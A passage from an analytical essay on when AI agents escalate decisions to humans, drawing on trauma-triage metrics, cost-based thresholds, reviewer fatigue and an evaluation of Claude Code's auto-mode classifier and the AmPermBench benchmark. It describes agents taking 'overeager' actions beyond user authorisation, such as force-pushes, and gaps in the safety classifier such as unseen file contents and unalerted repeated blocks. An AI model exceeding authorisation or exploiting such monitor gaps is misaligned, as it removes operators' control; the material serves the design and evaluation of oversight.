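| Rehn and colleagues | Oslo trauma hospital, 2001–07 | 10% | Not meaningful | 55% |
| Nordestgaard and colleagues | Children at four Danish trauma centres, 2014–24 | Unknown | Unknown | 81–95% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the studies define severe injury differently. The Danish registry covers only children whom a trauma team met, so it can't be used to count those the teams missed, and fewer than half of the children in it had injury scores. In the Oslo data, every patient without a team was severely injured, because the study excluded patients with minor injuries for whom no team was called. The matrix formula would therefore give 100% under-triage for a hospital that caught nine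 in ten of its severely injured patients.

Wider surveys show the same pattern. Kang and colleagues cite a review of 21 studies in which under-triage ranged from 1% to 71.9% and over-triage from 19% to 79%. *ACS' Recommendation for Trauma Patient Triage May Not Be Feasible*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes research on more than 93,000 American adults first assessed at ordinary hospitals. Under-triage was 69% and over-triage 53%, and the researchers doubted that the system could meet the benchmarks.

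Anaesthetists in Oslo came close. When one accompanied the ambulance, the miss rate was 2% and the unnecessary share 35%, compared with 17% and 66% for paramedics. Better judgement may have reduced both errors at once, which moving a threshold cannot do. But 65% of the patients the anaesthetists brought in had severe injuries, compared with 38% of the paramedics' patients, and a low unnecessary share is easier to achieve when most cases are serious.

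### An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, and 100 of them need a human. It escalates 400, including 70 of the 100 that need a human.

| | Escalated | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needed a human** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| **Did not need a human** | 330 | 9,570 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The four rates are:

- Miss rate: 30 ÷ 100 = 30%
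- Missed share of unescalated decisions: 30 ÷ 9,600 = 0.3%
- Unnecessary share of escalations: 330 ÷ 400 = 82.5%
- False-alarm rate: 330 ÷ 9,900 = 3.3%

A company selling this agent could truthfully advertise under-triage of 0.3% and over-triage of 3.3%, even though the agent misses 30% of the decisions it should escalate and more than four in five of its escalations are unnecessary.

If the agent never escalated anything, the missed share would be only 1%, well within the trauma standard of 5%. The operator could also lower the missed share by changing what counts as a decision. If the log included another 90,000 harmless steps, such as reading a file, the missed share would fall from 0.3% to 0.03% and the false-alarm rate from 3.3% to 0.33%, but the miss rate and the unnecessary share would not change.

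An operator should therefore set tolerances for the miss rate and the unnecessary share. The miss rate measures how well escalation protects people from the agent's mistakes, and the unnecessary share is the fraction of escalated decisions that didn't need a reviewer. The missed share is still useful to an auditor deciding how many of the agent's kept decisions to inspect, because it gives the chance that a randomly chosen one was a miss. The false-alarm rate is useful for comparing two agents on the same set of decisions.

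The miss rate is harder to obtain because the operator has to estimate the number of missed decisions from a sample of those the agent did not escalate. An auditor needs the same estimate to calculate the missed share, so reporting that instead does not avoid the difficulty.

### Whether an operator can borrow the 5%

The 5% limit barely constrains this agent if it applies to the missed share. It would matter if it applied to the miss rate, but trauma care doesn't support a 5% miss rate, since the College used a different formula and the trauma systems in the table above had miss rates between 10% and about 50%.

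The over-triage limit transfers even less well, because it depends on how often cases need a human. To meet a 5% miss rate, the agent would have to escalate 95 of the 100 decisions. If no more than 35% of its escalations could be unnecessary, it could make at most 146 in total, 51 of them unnecessary. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. In general, if *p* is the share of decisions that need a human, *m* the miss rate and *u* the unnecessary share, then:

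false-alarm rate = (1 − *m*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

With the Korean mix of patients, where *p* is 35%, the same two limits would allow a false-alarm rate of about 28%. The agent's rate would have to be about one-fiftieth of the ambulance crews', only because its work is mostly routine. An operator who insisted that no more than 35% of escalations be unnecessary would probably end up with an agent that seldom escalates.

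The errors also differ in their consequences. Trauma triage deals with a fairly narrow range of serious harms, so a single tolerance makes some sense there. An AI agent's errors can range from misfiling a document to deleting a customer database. At a miss rate of 5%, the agent in the example would fail to escalate five decisions a day, or 1,825 a year, which would be excellent if they all led to misfiled documents but disastrous if they all led to deleted databases.

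Operators should set their own tolerances for missed and unnecessary escalation rather than adopt the number used in trauma care. With each tolerance, they should state the formula used to calculate the rate and define when escalation is needed.

### Separate tolerances by severity of harm

The 2014 manual contains the beginnings of a better approach. It allowed 5% under-triage when this was defined as sending a severely injured patient to the wrong hospital, but only 1% when it was defined as a potentially preventable death. An operator can similarly group decisions by the worst harm a mistake could plausibly cause and set a tolerance for each group.

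The table below uses the example agent's 100 decisions and 30 misses. The division into groups and the tolerances are invented for illustration.

| Possible harm | Needed a human | Missed | Miss rate | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe and irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of customer records | 5 | 1 | 20% | 1% |
| Costly but correctable, such as quoting a client the wrong price | 25 | 4 | 16% | 5% |
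| Minor, such as filing a document in the wrong folder | 70 | 25 | 36% | 40% |

The overall miss rate of 30% doesn't show that the agent performs acceptably on minor matters and badly on the others. Judging the agent by this rate could also reward developers for the wrong improvement. If they eliminated 20 of the minor misses, the rate would drop to 10%, but the agent would still make one severe and irreversible mistake every day.

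The acceptable rate of unnecessary escalation should also vary, and should be higher for severe decisions than for minor ones. If nine in ten requests in the severe group are unnecessary, an agent that catches all five severe decisions would send reviewers 50 requests a day, which may be acceptable to prevent irreversible harm. At the same rate, the minor group would produce 420 requests a day to catch 42 decisions, most of which hardly matter.

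The grouping should account for other safeguards. Under-triage barely delayed care for heart attacks because a separate protocol identified those patients. Likewise, if deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days and someone checks them, a wrong deletion belongs in the correctable group. Adding such a safeguard may take less effort than making the agent ask more often.

One drawback of separate tolerances is that someone has to assign each decision to a group. If the agent does this itself, it could mistake a severe decision for a minor one and apply the lenient limit. Here too, rules based on facts about the action, such as whether a backup exists, are safer than the agent's own judgement.

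The miss rate is hardest to measure for severe decisions because they are the rarest. At five a day, 100 of them take 20 days to accumulate, and a 1% tolerance allows one miss in that time. A month with no misses would therefore be weak evidence that the agent meets the limit, and two misses could be bad luck. The operator should investigate each known miss in this group instead of waiting for the rate to exceed the limit.

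## Calculating a threshold from the costs of error and review

A tolerance limits how often an agent errs over thousands of decisions, but the agent has to choose whether to act or escalate on each one. An operator can derive a rule for that choice from the cost of a wrong action and the cost of a human review.

Suppose an agent is about to refund a customer. A reviewer would take three minutes to check the refund, at a cost of £2 in wages, and a wrong refund costs the company £40 on average. If the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong, acting alone has an expected cost of £4, so it should ask. If the chance is 2%, the expected cost is 80p and asking would waste money. The two options cost the same at 5%, which is £2 divided by £40.

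In general, if *e* is the chance that the agent is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong action and *c* the cost of a review, the agent should escalate when:

*e* × *L* > *c*

The escalation threshold, expressed as a chance of being right, is therefore 1 − *c*/*L*. It depends only on the cost ratio *R* = *L*/*c*, so it can be written as 1 − 1/*R*. A ratio of 4 gives a threshold of 75%, 20 gives 95%, and 100 gives 99%.

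### Chow's rule and the cost of biased confidence

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the rule to papers that Chow published in 1957 and 1970 about classifiers with a "reject option", which can decline to label a doubtful case. Applying the rule requires knowing only whether the classifier's chance of being right is above the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the classifier should label any case where its chance of being right exceeds 80%, whether that chance is 88% or 96%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore overstates the requirement when it objects that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

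DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju restated the rule for language models and proved two theorems about it. First, if the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated, 1 − 1/*R* is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. Second, if its confidence is too high or too low by a constant amount, expected cost rises with the size of the bias.

The proof of the second theorem treats the bias as a shift in the threshold. An agent that should escalate when its chance of being right is below 95%, but overestimates that chance by 10 percentage points, will act whenever the true chance is at least 85%. At 85%, acting on a refund costs £6 on average, compared with £2 for a review.

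Large overconfidence can cost more than large underconfidence. An underconfident agent wastes at most £2 on any one refund, while an overconfident agent can lose up to £38 more than a review would have cost. The theorem also assumes the same bias on every decision, but biases varied by subject in the models DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested.

Both theorems take the costs as known and fixed. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule in terms of expected loss, which allows for stakes that vary. A £2 review is justified for a 1% chance of a £10,000 mistake, an expected loss of £100, but not for a 4% chance of a £40 mistake, an expected loss of £1.60.

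### Reviewers who miss errors

So far the reviewer has stopped every bad action. If reviewers stop only a share *h* of them, the catch rate, then escalating costs the review plus the errors that still get through:

*c* + (1 − *h*) × *e* × *L*

This is cheaper than acting alone when:

*e* > *c* ÷ (*h* × *L*), or *e* > 1 ÷ (*h* × *R*)

The table gives the break-even chance of error, above which escalation is worthwhile. The last row uses a published catch rate, discussed in the section on keeping human review effective.

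| Catch rate | Cost ratio 5 | Cost ratio 20 | Cost ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| 13.6% | Never pays | 37% | 7% |

With a cost ratio of 20 and the weakest reviewer, the escalation threshold falls from 95% to about 63%. If the operator keeps it at 95%, the agent will still escalate a refund with a 10% chance of error. Acting on that refund costs £4, while escalating it costs £2 for the review and £3.46 for the errors the reviewer misses, which is £1.46 more.

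This does not make it safe for the agent to act with a 30% chance of error. Each such refund would lose £12 on average, and a reviewer who caught every mistake would cut that to £2. Improving the review, or not giving the agent refunds it handles this badly, would save far more than adjusting the threshold.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive a threshold of the same form for people who decide which AI drafts to check. It equals the cost of reviewer time divided by the product of review effectiveness and the cost of an escaped error. Their reviewers also choose how long to spend on each draft. Each extra minute catches fewer errors than the one before, so reviewers should spend longer on drafts where an error is more likely or would cost more. For a 5% chance of a £1,000 error, a £2 glance that catches half of all errors brings the total expected cost to £27, while a £10 check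 that catches 90% brings it to £15. For a 5% chance of a £40 error, neither check is worth its cost.

The catch rate may also depend on the threshold, because reviewers tire. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used a language model and a set of fixed rules to score the risk of 125 actions by coding agents. Turan assumed that letting through one of the most dangerous actions cost 50 times as much as a needless escalation. If reviewers never made mistakes, the lowest-cost policy was to escalate almost everything.

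Turan then simulated a reviewer who was perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and became steadily worse after that. Escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 64% of actions let 42% through. This shows how a threshold can be too cautious even for an operator who cares only about safety. The simulation can't show where the best threshold lies for real reviewers, because Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and two-thirds of the test actions were ones that a person should have approved or blocked, a much higher share than in routine work.

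### Reviewers who spoil correct decisions

Reviewers sometimes reject or alter actions that were right. If they spoil a share *s* of the correct actions they see, and a spoiled action costs as much as any other error, escalation pays when:

*e* > (1/*R* + *s*) ÷ (*h* + *s*)

With a cost ratio of 20 and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, the break-even chance of error is about 6% if the reviewer never spoils a correct action and about 12% if the reviewer spoils one in twenty (*s* = 0.05). The second reviewer is not worth consulting when the chance of error is below about 6%, however high the cost ratio, because a higher ratio also increases the harm from the reviewer's own mistakes. Wrongly blocking a refund often does less harm than wrongly paying one, in which case an operator can reduce *s* in proportion.

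In some handovers, the person redoes the task without using the agent's answer. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) shows that the agent should then keep the decision if its chance of being right is at least *a* − 1/*R*, where *a* is the person's accuracy and *R* is the cost of an error divided by the cost of the person's time. If the person is right 90% of the time and *R* is 20, the threshold is 85%. Even if the person's time were free, the agent should keep any decision it is more than 90% likely to get right.

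Bansal and colleagues assume that the person is equally accurate on every task. If people also struggle with the cases that are hard for the agent, their average accuracy overstates what escalation would achieve. An operator should measure reviewers' accuracy on the kinds of decision the agent would send them.

### The cost of waiting

Escalation also delays the work. If the customer waits two hours for the refund and the delay costs the company £3 in goodwill, escalating costs £5 instead of £2. The break-even chance of error for a perfect reviewer rises from 5% to 12.5%.

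Each review also delays everything behind it in the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo include this delay in the cost of reviewer time, so their threshold changes with the workload. In one worked example, a shift towards riskier drafts lengthened the queue and raised the break-even chance of error from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers therefore passed more drafts unchecked, although more drafts contained errors. This minimises the total cost for a team of fixed size, but the cost of those errors may justify hiring another reviewer.

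Costs also accumulate over the steps of a task. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) estimates the total by multiplying how often an agent is likely to reach each kind of step by the cost of handling it, with or without a person, and adding a penalty for errors in unreviewed steps. Even an agent that escalates only 5% of its steps will stop twice, on average, in a task of 40 steps.

### Net benefit

Trauma researchers compare triage tools using net benefit, a measure that contains the same cost ratio. It starts from the lowest risk at which someone would choose treatment. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. At 20%, the biopsy is four times as likely to be unnecessary as to find a cancer, so if he is indifferent, he must regard a missed cancer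 as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that someone with a 5% threshold regards an untreated disease as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

For an agent that makes *N* decisions, with *W* warranted escalations, *U* unnecessary ones and a break-even chance of error *t*:

net benefit = *W*/*N* − (*U*/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

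With a perfect reviewer, *t* is 1/*R*, so each unnecessary escalation counts 1/(*R* − 1) as much as a warranted one. For the refunds, that is 1/19 rather than 1/20, because catching a £40 error saves only £38 after paying £2 for the review, and £38 is 19 times the cost of a needless review.

The agent in the earlier example made 10,000 decisions a day, with 70 warranted escalations, 330 unnecessary ones and 30 misses. At a cost ratio of 20, it scores 70 − 330/19, or about 53, which is equivalent to 53 warranted escalations with no unnecessary ones. Never escalating would score zero, and escalating everything would score 100 − 9,900/19, or about −421. The agent beats never escalating if the cost ratio is above about 5.7, and beats escalating everything if the ratio is below 320. An operator who is unsure whether an error costs as much as 10 reviews or 200 can therefore still conclude that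 the agent is better than both alternatives.

Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, used net benefit to choose among triage tools for English ambulance crews. They tested 22 tools on 2,607 patients and found four that offered the best available trade-offs. These ranged from a tool that missed 90% of the patients who would have benefited from a trauma centre, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, to one that missed 28%, with a false-alarm rate of 24%.

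A tool that missed 63% of the patients who needed a trauma centre and had a false-alarm rate of 5% was the best choice for anyone willing to accept between 6 and 16 false alarms for each patient correctly identified, which corresponds to a cost ratio between 7 and 17. The best tool missed so many because only about 3% of injured patients needed a trauma centre, so even a small rise in the false-alarm rate would send many others there. The figures assume that crews follow the tool exactly. In practice they also use their own judgement, which may catch some of the patients it misses.

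Gianola and colleagues also used net benefit, but favoured a French tool that missed only 8% of severe injuries and had a false-alarm rate of 59%. In the study that tested it, 46% of patients were severely injured. If only 3% were severely injured, the error rates stayed the same, and a missed patient counted as four false alarms, using the tool would be worse than sending nobody to a trauma centre. An operator who tunes an agent on difficult test cases could make the same mistake, because a threshold that performs well on those cases may produce mostly needless escalations in routine work.

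### Thresholds chosen to meet a tolerance

An operator can avoid putting a price on errors by capping the losses from decisions the agent keeps, or by fixing the share of decisions it keeps. Franc and colleagues proved that both methods, like the cost-based one, lead to a rule of escalating decisions whose expected loss exceeds a cutoff, and the methods differ only in where that cutoff falls. Choosing a cap or a share therefore implies a ratio between the costs of error and review, even if nobody has calculated it.

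*Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index*, the 2025 study of injured Korean children, shows how surprising the implied ratio can be. The researchers wanted cutoffs for a score that combines blood pressure, heart rate and consciousness, with lower values indicating greater danger. One method maximised the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The other aimed for the borrowed trauma limits, a 5% miss rate and a 35% false-alarm rate. Of 333,995 children, 240 died in hospital. With the same three age groups, the two methods gave these results:

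| Method | Deaths missed | Miss rate | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden index | 37 | 15.4% | About 7,600 | 2.3% |
| Tolerances | 22 | 9.2% | About 103,300 | 30.9% |

The researchers prefer the tolerance method because triage should above all avoid missing patients. It identified 15 more of the children who died, but raised about 95,700 more false alarms, or roughly 6,400 for each additional child. That many false alarms could be justified if they saved a life, but the study can't show how many of these children would have survived with better care. Nobody chose the figure of 6,400, which results from a method that gives no weight to false alarms until they reach 35%.

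The Youden index also implies a ratio, because it gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight. In this group, about 1,400 children survived for each one who died, so the index counts one missed death as equal to about 1,400 false alarms. The cutoffs are also unstable because there were so few deaths. Among children aged 10 to 14, the tolerance method missed one of 38 deaths, a miss rate of 2.6%, and a second miss would have doubled that rate.

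Calculating from costs makes such assumptions visible, but the result can still be very sensitive to them. *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries* (Pollard, Fuller and colleagues, 2022) modelled nine triage tools for England. It measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health, for which English decision makers will usually pay £20,000 to £30,000. At £20,000 per QALY, the most cost-effective tool missed 72% of severe injuries, while at £30,000 the most cost-effective tool missed 12.5%. The two tools differed by £339 and 0.013 QALYs per patient, or about five days of full health, so small changes in the assumptions could reverse their order.

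The researchers also assumed that trauma centres help only patients with an Injury Severity Score of at least 16. When they instead assumed that patients with scores of 9 to 15 received a quarter of that benefit, the best tool at £30,000 became one that sent almost everyone to a trauma centre. *Major Trauma Triage Tool Study (MATTS) expert consensus-derived injury assessment tool* reports that economic evaluations have consistently found the American College of Surgeons' sensitivity target too expensive, but that conclusion depends on assumptions such as which patients benefit from trauma centres. An operator should likewise calculate the threshold with the lowest and highest plausible costs and see how much the agent's behaviour would change.

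A cap on reviews makes more sense when the costs have no common unit, or when reviewers can handle only a limited number of requests. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) chooses thresholds that produce the most correct decisions within a fixed review budget, though it assumes perfect reviewers. The operator can still work out the implied cost ratio and judge whether it is reasonable. If the least risky decision sent for review has a 2% chance of error, the operator is treating an error as if it cost as much as 50 reviews.

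Designers of trauma tools have seldom been this explicit. *'Endless variation on a theme'*, an analysis of British and international triage tools, found that the tools did not define the trade-off they were meant to achieve. London's ambulance service revised its tool during the COVID-19 epidemic to keep trauma centres from being overwhelmed, and kept using the revised version afterwards. Without a stated trade-off, it is hard to tell whether a cutoff introduced for an emergency still suits normal conditions.

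### Rare catastrophic harms

Expected cost is a poor guide to harms that are very rare and very large. Suppose that wrongly deleting a company's main database would cost £5 million and that a review costs £2. Consulting a perfect reviewer saves money on average if the chance of error exceeds 1 in 2.5 million. No agent can estimate its own reliability that precisely. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below this level, an operator would need to observe about 7.5 million such decisions without an error.

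The operator may not even know which harms to include. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure in advance, and that thorough testing of multi-step behaviour is too expensive for most companies. Expected cost also treats one £5 million loss as equivalent to 125,000 wrong refunds of £40, although a company that could absorb the refunds over several years might not survive losing £5 million at once.

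A fixed rule is safer for such actions. For example, the agent always escalates before deleting a database, however confident it is. The operator can apply this rule without estimating a probability, and an auditor can easily check whether the agent followed it. The list of such actions has to be short, or reviewers will tire, as they did in Turan's simulation.

The protection a fixed rule provides still depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. A reviewer who stops 13.6% of wrongful deletions easily justifies the £2 cost, but still lets through about 86 of every 100. Reducing the damage from each wrongful deletion may protect the company better. If a tested backup cut that cost to £5,000, the break-even chance of error would rise to 1 in 2,500, a rate an operator has some hope of measuring.

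## Writing the rules that trigger escalation

An operator usually turns its tolerances and cost calculations into rules, such as "ask before any refund above £200". The agent or the software around it then checks each action against these rules. Trauma triage criteria are a useful model, because trauma registries show how many severe injuries each criterion finds and how many needless call-outs it causes.

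### How triage criteria are built

Trauma criteria usually cover four things. Vital signs show how the body is coping, and the American guideline includes a breathing rate below 10 or above 29 a minute. Visible injuries include amputations and stab wounds to the torso. The mechanism is how the injury happened, for example in a long fall or a crash that threw someone from a car. Special circumstances, such as old age or blood-thinning drugs, make the same injury more dangerous.

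Older versions of the American guideline had crews work through these groups in order, starting with vital signs. Crews found this too complex, and the steps didn't match the order in which they got information. The American College of Surgeons' *2021 Field Triage Guidelines* (2022), a slide presentation, quotes one explanation: "I see the wreck before I see the patient." The 2021 revision sorts the criteria by risk instead. Patients who meet any red criterion should go to the highest-level trauma centre in the region, while those who meet only yellow criteria can go to a lower-level one.

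The revision also made some criteria easier to apply. "Pelvic fractures" became "suspected pelvic fracture", which a crew can judge without an X-ray. A score of 13 or less on a scale of consciousness became "unable to follow commands", which Newgard and colleagues considered about as accurate and much simpler. An agent's triggers also have to depend on something it can observe at the time, so "ask before emailing anyone outside the company" is easier to apply than "ask if the user might object".

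In 2011, the American panel would add a criterion only if at least 20% of the patients who met it were seriously injured. That percentage depends on how common serious injuries are, so the 2021 panel used measures that do not, including the positive likelihood ratio:

positive likelihood ratio = (1 − miss rate) ÷ false-alarm rate

Suppose that 30% of seriously injured patients meet a criterion, compared with 5% of other patients. The ratio is 6 wherever crews use the criterion. If one patient in ten is seriously injured, 40% of those who meet the criterion will be. If only one in a hundred is, the figure drops to about 6%. The criterion would then fail the 2011 test, even though it distinguishes the two groups just as well.

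A single criterion usually raises few false alarms but misses most serious injuries, so triage tools combine many criteria. In the Korean data from Kang and colleagues, vital signs alone identified 38% of severely injured patients, and 31% of the patients they flagged did not have severe injuries. Adding visible injuries raised these figures to 46% and 41%, and adding the mechanism of injury raised them to 70% and 49%.

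### What each criterion catches and costs

Buljo and colleagues read the ambulance records of 2,508 patients at a Norwegian trauma centre to see which criteria each patient had met. They counted each patient once, under the highest-priority criterion the patient met. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Highest-priority criterion met | Patients | Severely injured | Other patients for each severely injured one |
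|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal breathing | 256 | 111 | 1.3 |
| Reduced consciousness | 259 | 55 | 3.7 |
| Injuries to two parts of the body | 327 | 34 | 8.6 |
| Fall from a height | 76 | 7 | 9.9 |
| Other mechanisms, such as car crashes | 257 | 2 | 128 |
| Patient factors only, such as age over 60 | 256 | 33 | 6.8 |
| None | 450 | 11 | 40 |

Dropping every mechanism criterion except falls would have avoided 255 needless call-outs over five years, about one a week, and missed two severe injuries. Dropping falls as well would have avoided only 69 more needless call-outs and missed up to seven more severe injuries. The mechanism criteria performed badly as a group, but the falls criterion was worth keeping, which is a reason to evaluate triggers individually.

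The Norwegian criteria make the opposite mistake with patient factors such as old age, which are reasons to call the team more readily but are not sufficient by themselves. If they had been sufficient, the miss rate would have fallen from 11.5% to 2.9%, with 223 more needless call-outs. Patient factors would also have identified severe injuries more efficiently than injury to two parts of the body, which is sufficient to call a team. The real number of extra needless call-outs would probably be higher, because the registry omits many older people with minor injuries whom no team met.

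The 450 patients in the last row satisfied no recorded criterion, but a team met them anyway, often because the ambulance crew was concerned. Some of the records may have been incomplete. Even so, a hospital can measure the extra work created by a rule that lets people call for help whenever they are worried.

The researchers counted each patient only under the highest-priority criterion the patient met. Ten criteria had fewer than ten patients each, too few to judge. Massive bleeding had only nine, none severely injured, but this doesn't show that the criterion is useless. Severely injured patients who were bleeding heavily often had low blood pressure too, and the researchers counted them under that. Before deleting a trigger that rarely finds anything, an operator should check whether another trigger is catching the same cases first.

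### A full team or a limited one

If few patients who meet a criterion have severe injuries, a hospital can keep the criterion but send a smaller team. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* (Rehn, Lossius and colleagues, 2012) describes how the hospital in Stavanger did this in 2009. The hospital sent the full team of 13 for abnormal vital signs, an obvious severe injury, or two or more worrying injury mechanisms or patient factors. For only one such mechanism or factor, it sent a team of four, which could call the others if the patient turned out to be unstable.

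The miss rate fell from 28.4% to 19.1%. The share of call-outs that were unnecessary rose from 61.5% to 71.6%, but the average unnecessary call-out used 3.5 hours of staff time instead of 6.5. As a result, the staff time wasted for each severely injured patient fell slightly, from 7.4 hours to 7.1.

In 2018 the new national plan required the hospital to go back to a single full team. *Changing from a two-tiered to a one-tiered trauma team activation protocol* (Thorsen, Narvestad and colleagues, 2021) found that the miss rate doubled, from 18 of 122 severely injured patients to 31 of 102. The share of activations that were unnecessary stayed at about 84%. Most of the missed patients had a risk factor that would previously have called out the small team. The researchers suspect that crews hesitated to call 13 people for a patient who seemed stable.

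Neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of tiers, because the hospital also changed its written criteria each time. But the miss rate fell when the hospital added the small team and rose when it removed it, and the two results together are more convincing than either alone. Buljo and colleagues' hospital has since introduced a smaller team for patients who meet only mechanism criteria or patient factors. In Sweden, which also has two tiers, cutting back limited alerts had no clear effect on the miss rate.

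For an agent, the limited response could be an automatic lookup, a check by a second model, or a short delay during which someone can cancel the action. A first check that takes little effort lets an operator keep triggers that are right one time in fifty, which it would likely switch off if the only response were to interrupt a person.

### Triggers for an agent

The groups of trauma criteria have rough equivalents for agents:

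| Trauma criteria | Equivalent for an agent | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | Size of the action | A payment above a spending limit; a change to more than 100 records |
| Visible injuries | Type of action | Permanent deletion; publication |
| Mechanism | How the agent came to propose it | An instruction on a web page; a password the agent found after its own failed |
| Special circumstances | Who or what it affects | A live system; another team's files |

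Fixed triggers, which apply however confident the agent is, suit actions that are irreversible, exceed what the user authorised, affect other people, or cost more than a set amount. Irreversible actions appear to be rare enough to escalate every time. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions that agents took through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026, and 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day would escalate 80 of them. But nearly half of the actions were software work, and a much larger share would be irreversible for an agent that mainly writes to customers.

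The software also has to recognise which actions a fixed trigger covers. A spending limit is easy to check, but a tool's description may not make clear whether the tool can delete data or send it outside the company. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach? (2026)*, a language model sorted 100 unfamiliar tools into permission categories. Its labels matched the human ones on the main action for 90% of the tools, but on the full set of actions for only 69%. The researchers deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model would probably do better on a typical set. An operator with a few dozen tools can label them by hand.

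A score-based trigger estimates the risk of each action and escalates those above a cutoff. It can cover situations that nobody listed in advance, but it depends on the quality of the estimate. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared models that decide which permissions an agent needs for a task. At their standard settings, a small specialised model withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%. Which model was better depended on how much work the operator wanted to automate. The specialised model left less risk when the system handled up to 84% of tasks automatically, but only Haiku could handle more than that.

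Some actions should be off limits to an agent even with human approval. Anyone who needs one done must then do it another way, so a tired reviewer cannot approve it carelessly. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes "deny" rules that still apply when a user has turned off the other permission checks. It also describes "ask" rules, which always trigger a request for approval.

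*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises against stopping the agent at every low-level operation, because that obscures the decision the reviewer is supposed to make. A reviewer can judge a single request to "refund £300 to this customer for a damaged table" more easily than three separate requests to open the order, update the ledger and send an email.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked users before running commands or changing files, and they accepted 93% of its requests. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which software makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

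1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed, but auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python script.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is a language model with instructions for judging actions. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it raises no objection, the action goes ahead.
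4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage considers the same material again and reasons before it answers. Auto mode blocks the action only if this stage also objects.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops and a person decides what to do. If it is running where there is nobody to ask, the session ends.

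The classifier applies more than twenty default rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, bypassing review, and affecting other people's work. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions. Without this information, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks job abc123, the classifier cannot check whose job that is.

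Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Benign actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage can release an action that the first stage flagged, but it cannot block one that the first stage passed. It can therefore reduce false alarms, but it cannot reduce misses and may add to them. In these tests, it released about 95% of the benign actions it received and 11% of the overeager ones.

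That exchange is better when overeager actions are rarer. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were overeager, the second stage would prevent about 810 wrongful blocks and let through one more overeager action. It would be worthwhile if a miss did less harm than about 780 wrongful blocks. If 100 in every 10,000 were overeager, the break-even figure would fall to about 77.

After a wrongful block, an agent usually has to retry once and no human review is needed, but blocks accumulate. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 actions on average with the first stage alone, or about 5,000 with both stages. The limits depend on how often an agent is blocked, not on how severe the blocked actions are, so an agent could try once to delete a live database, be blocked and carry on without anyone being told. An operator may want some blocks to alert a person immediately.

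In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. For the most dangerous actions, an operator could avoid the problem by requiring the user to name the action. The 17% is also imprecise because it represents about nine of 52 actions. The true rate for actions like these could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

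### AmPermBench

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently and found far higher error rates. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Many are vague, and each environment contains similar items that the user has not authorised the agent to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unsafe.

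| | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Actions the classifier examined | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

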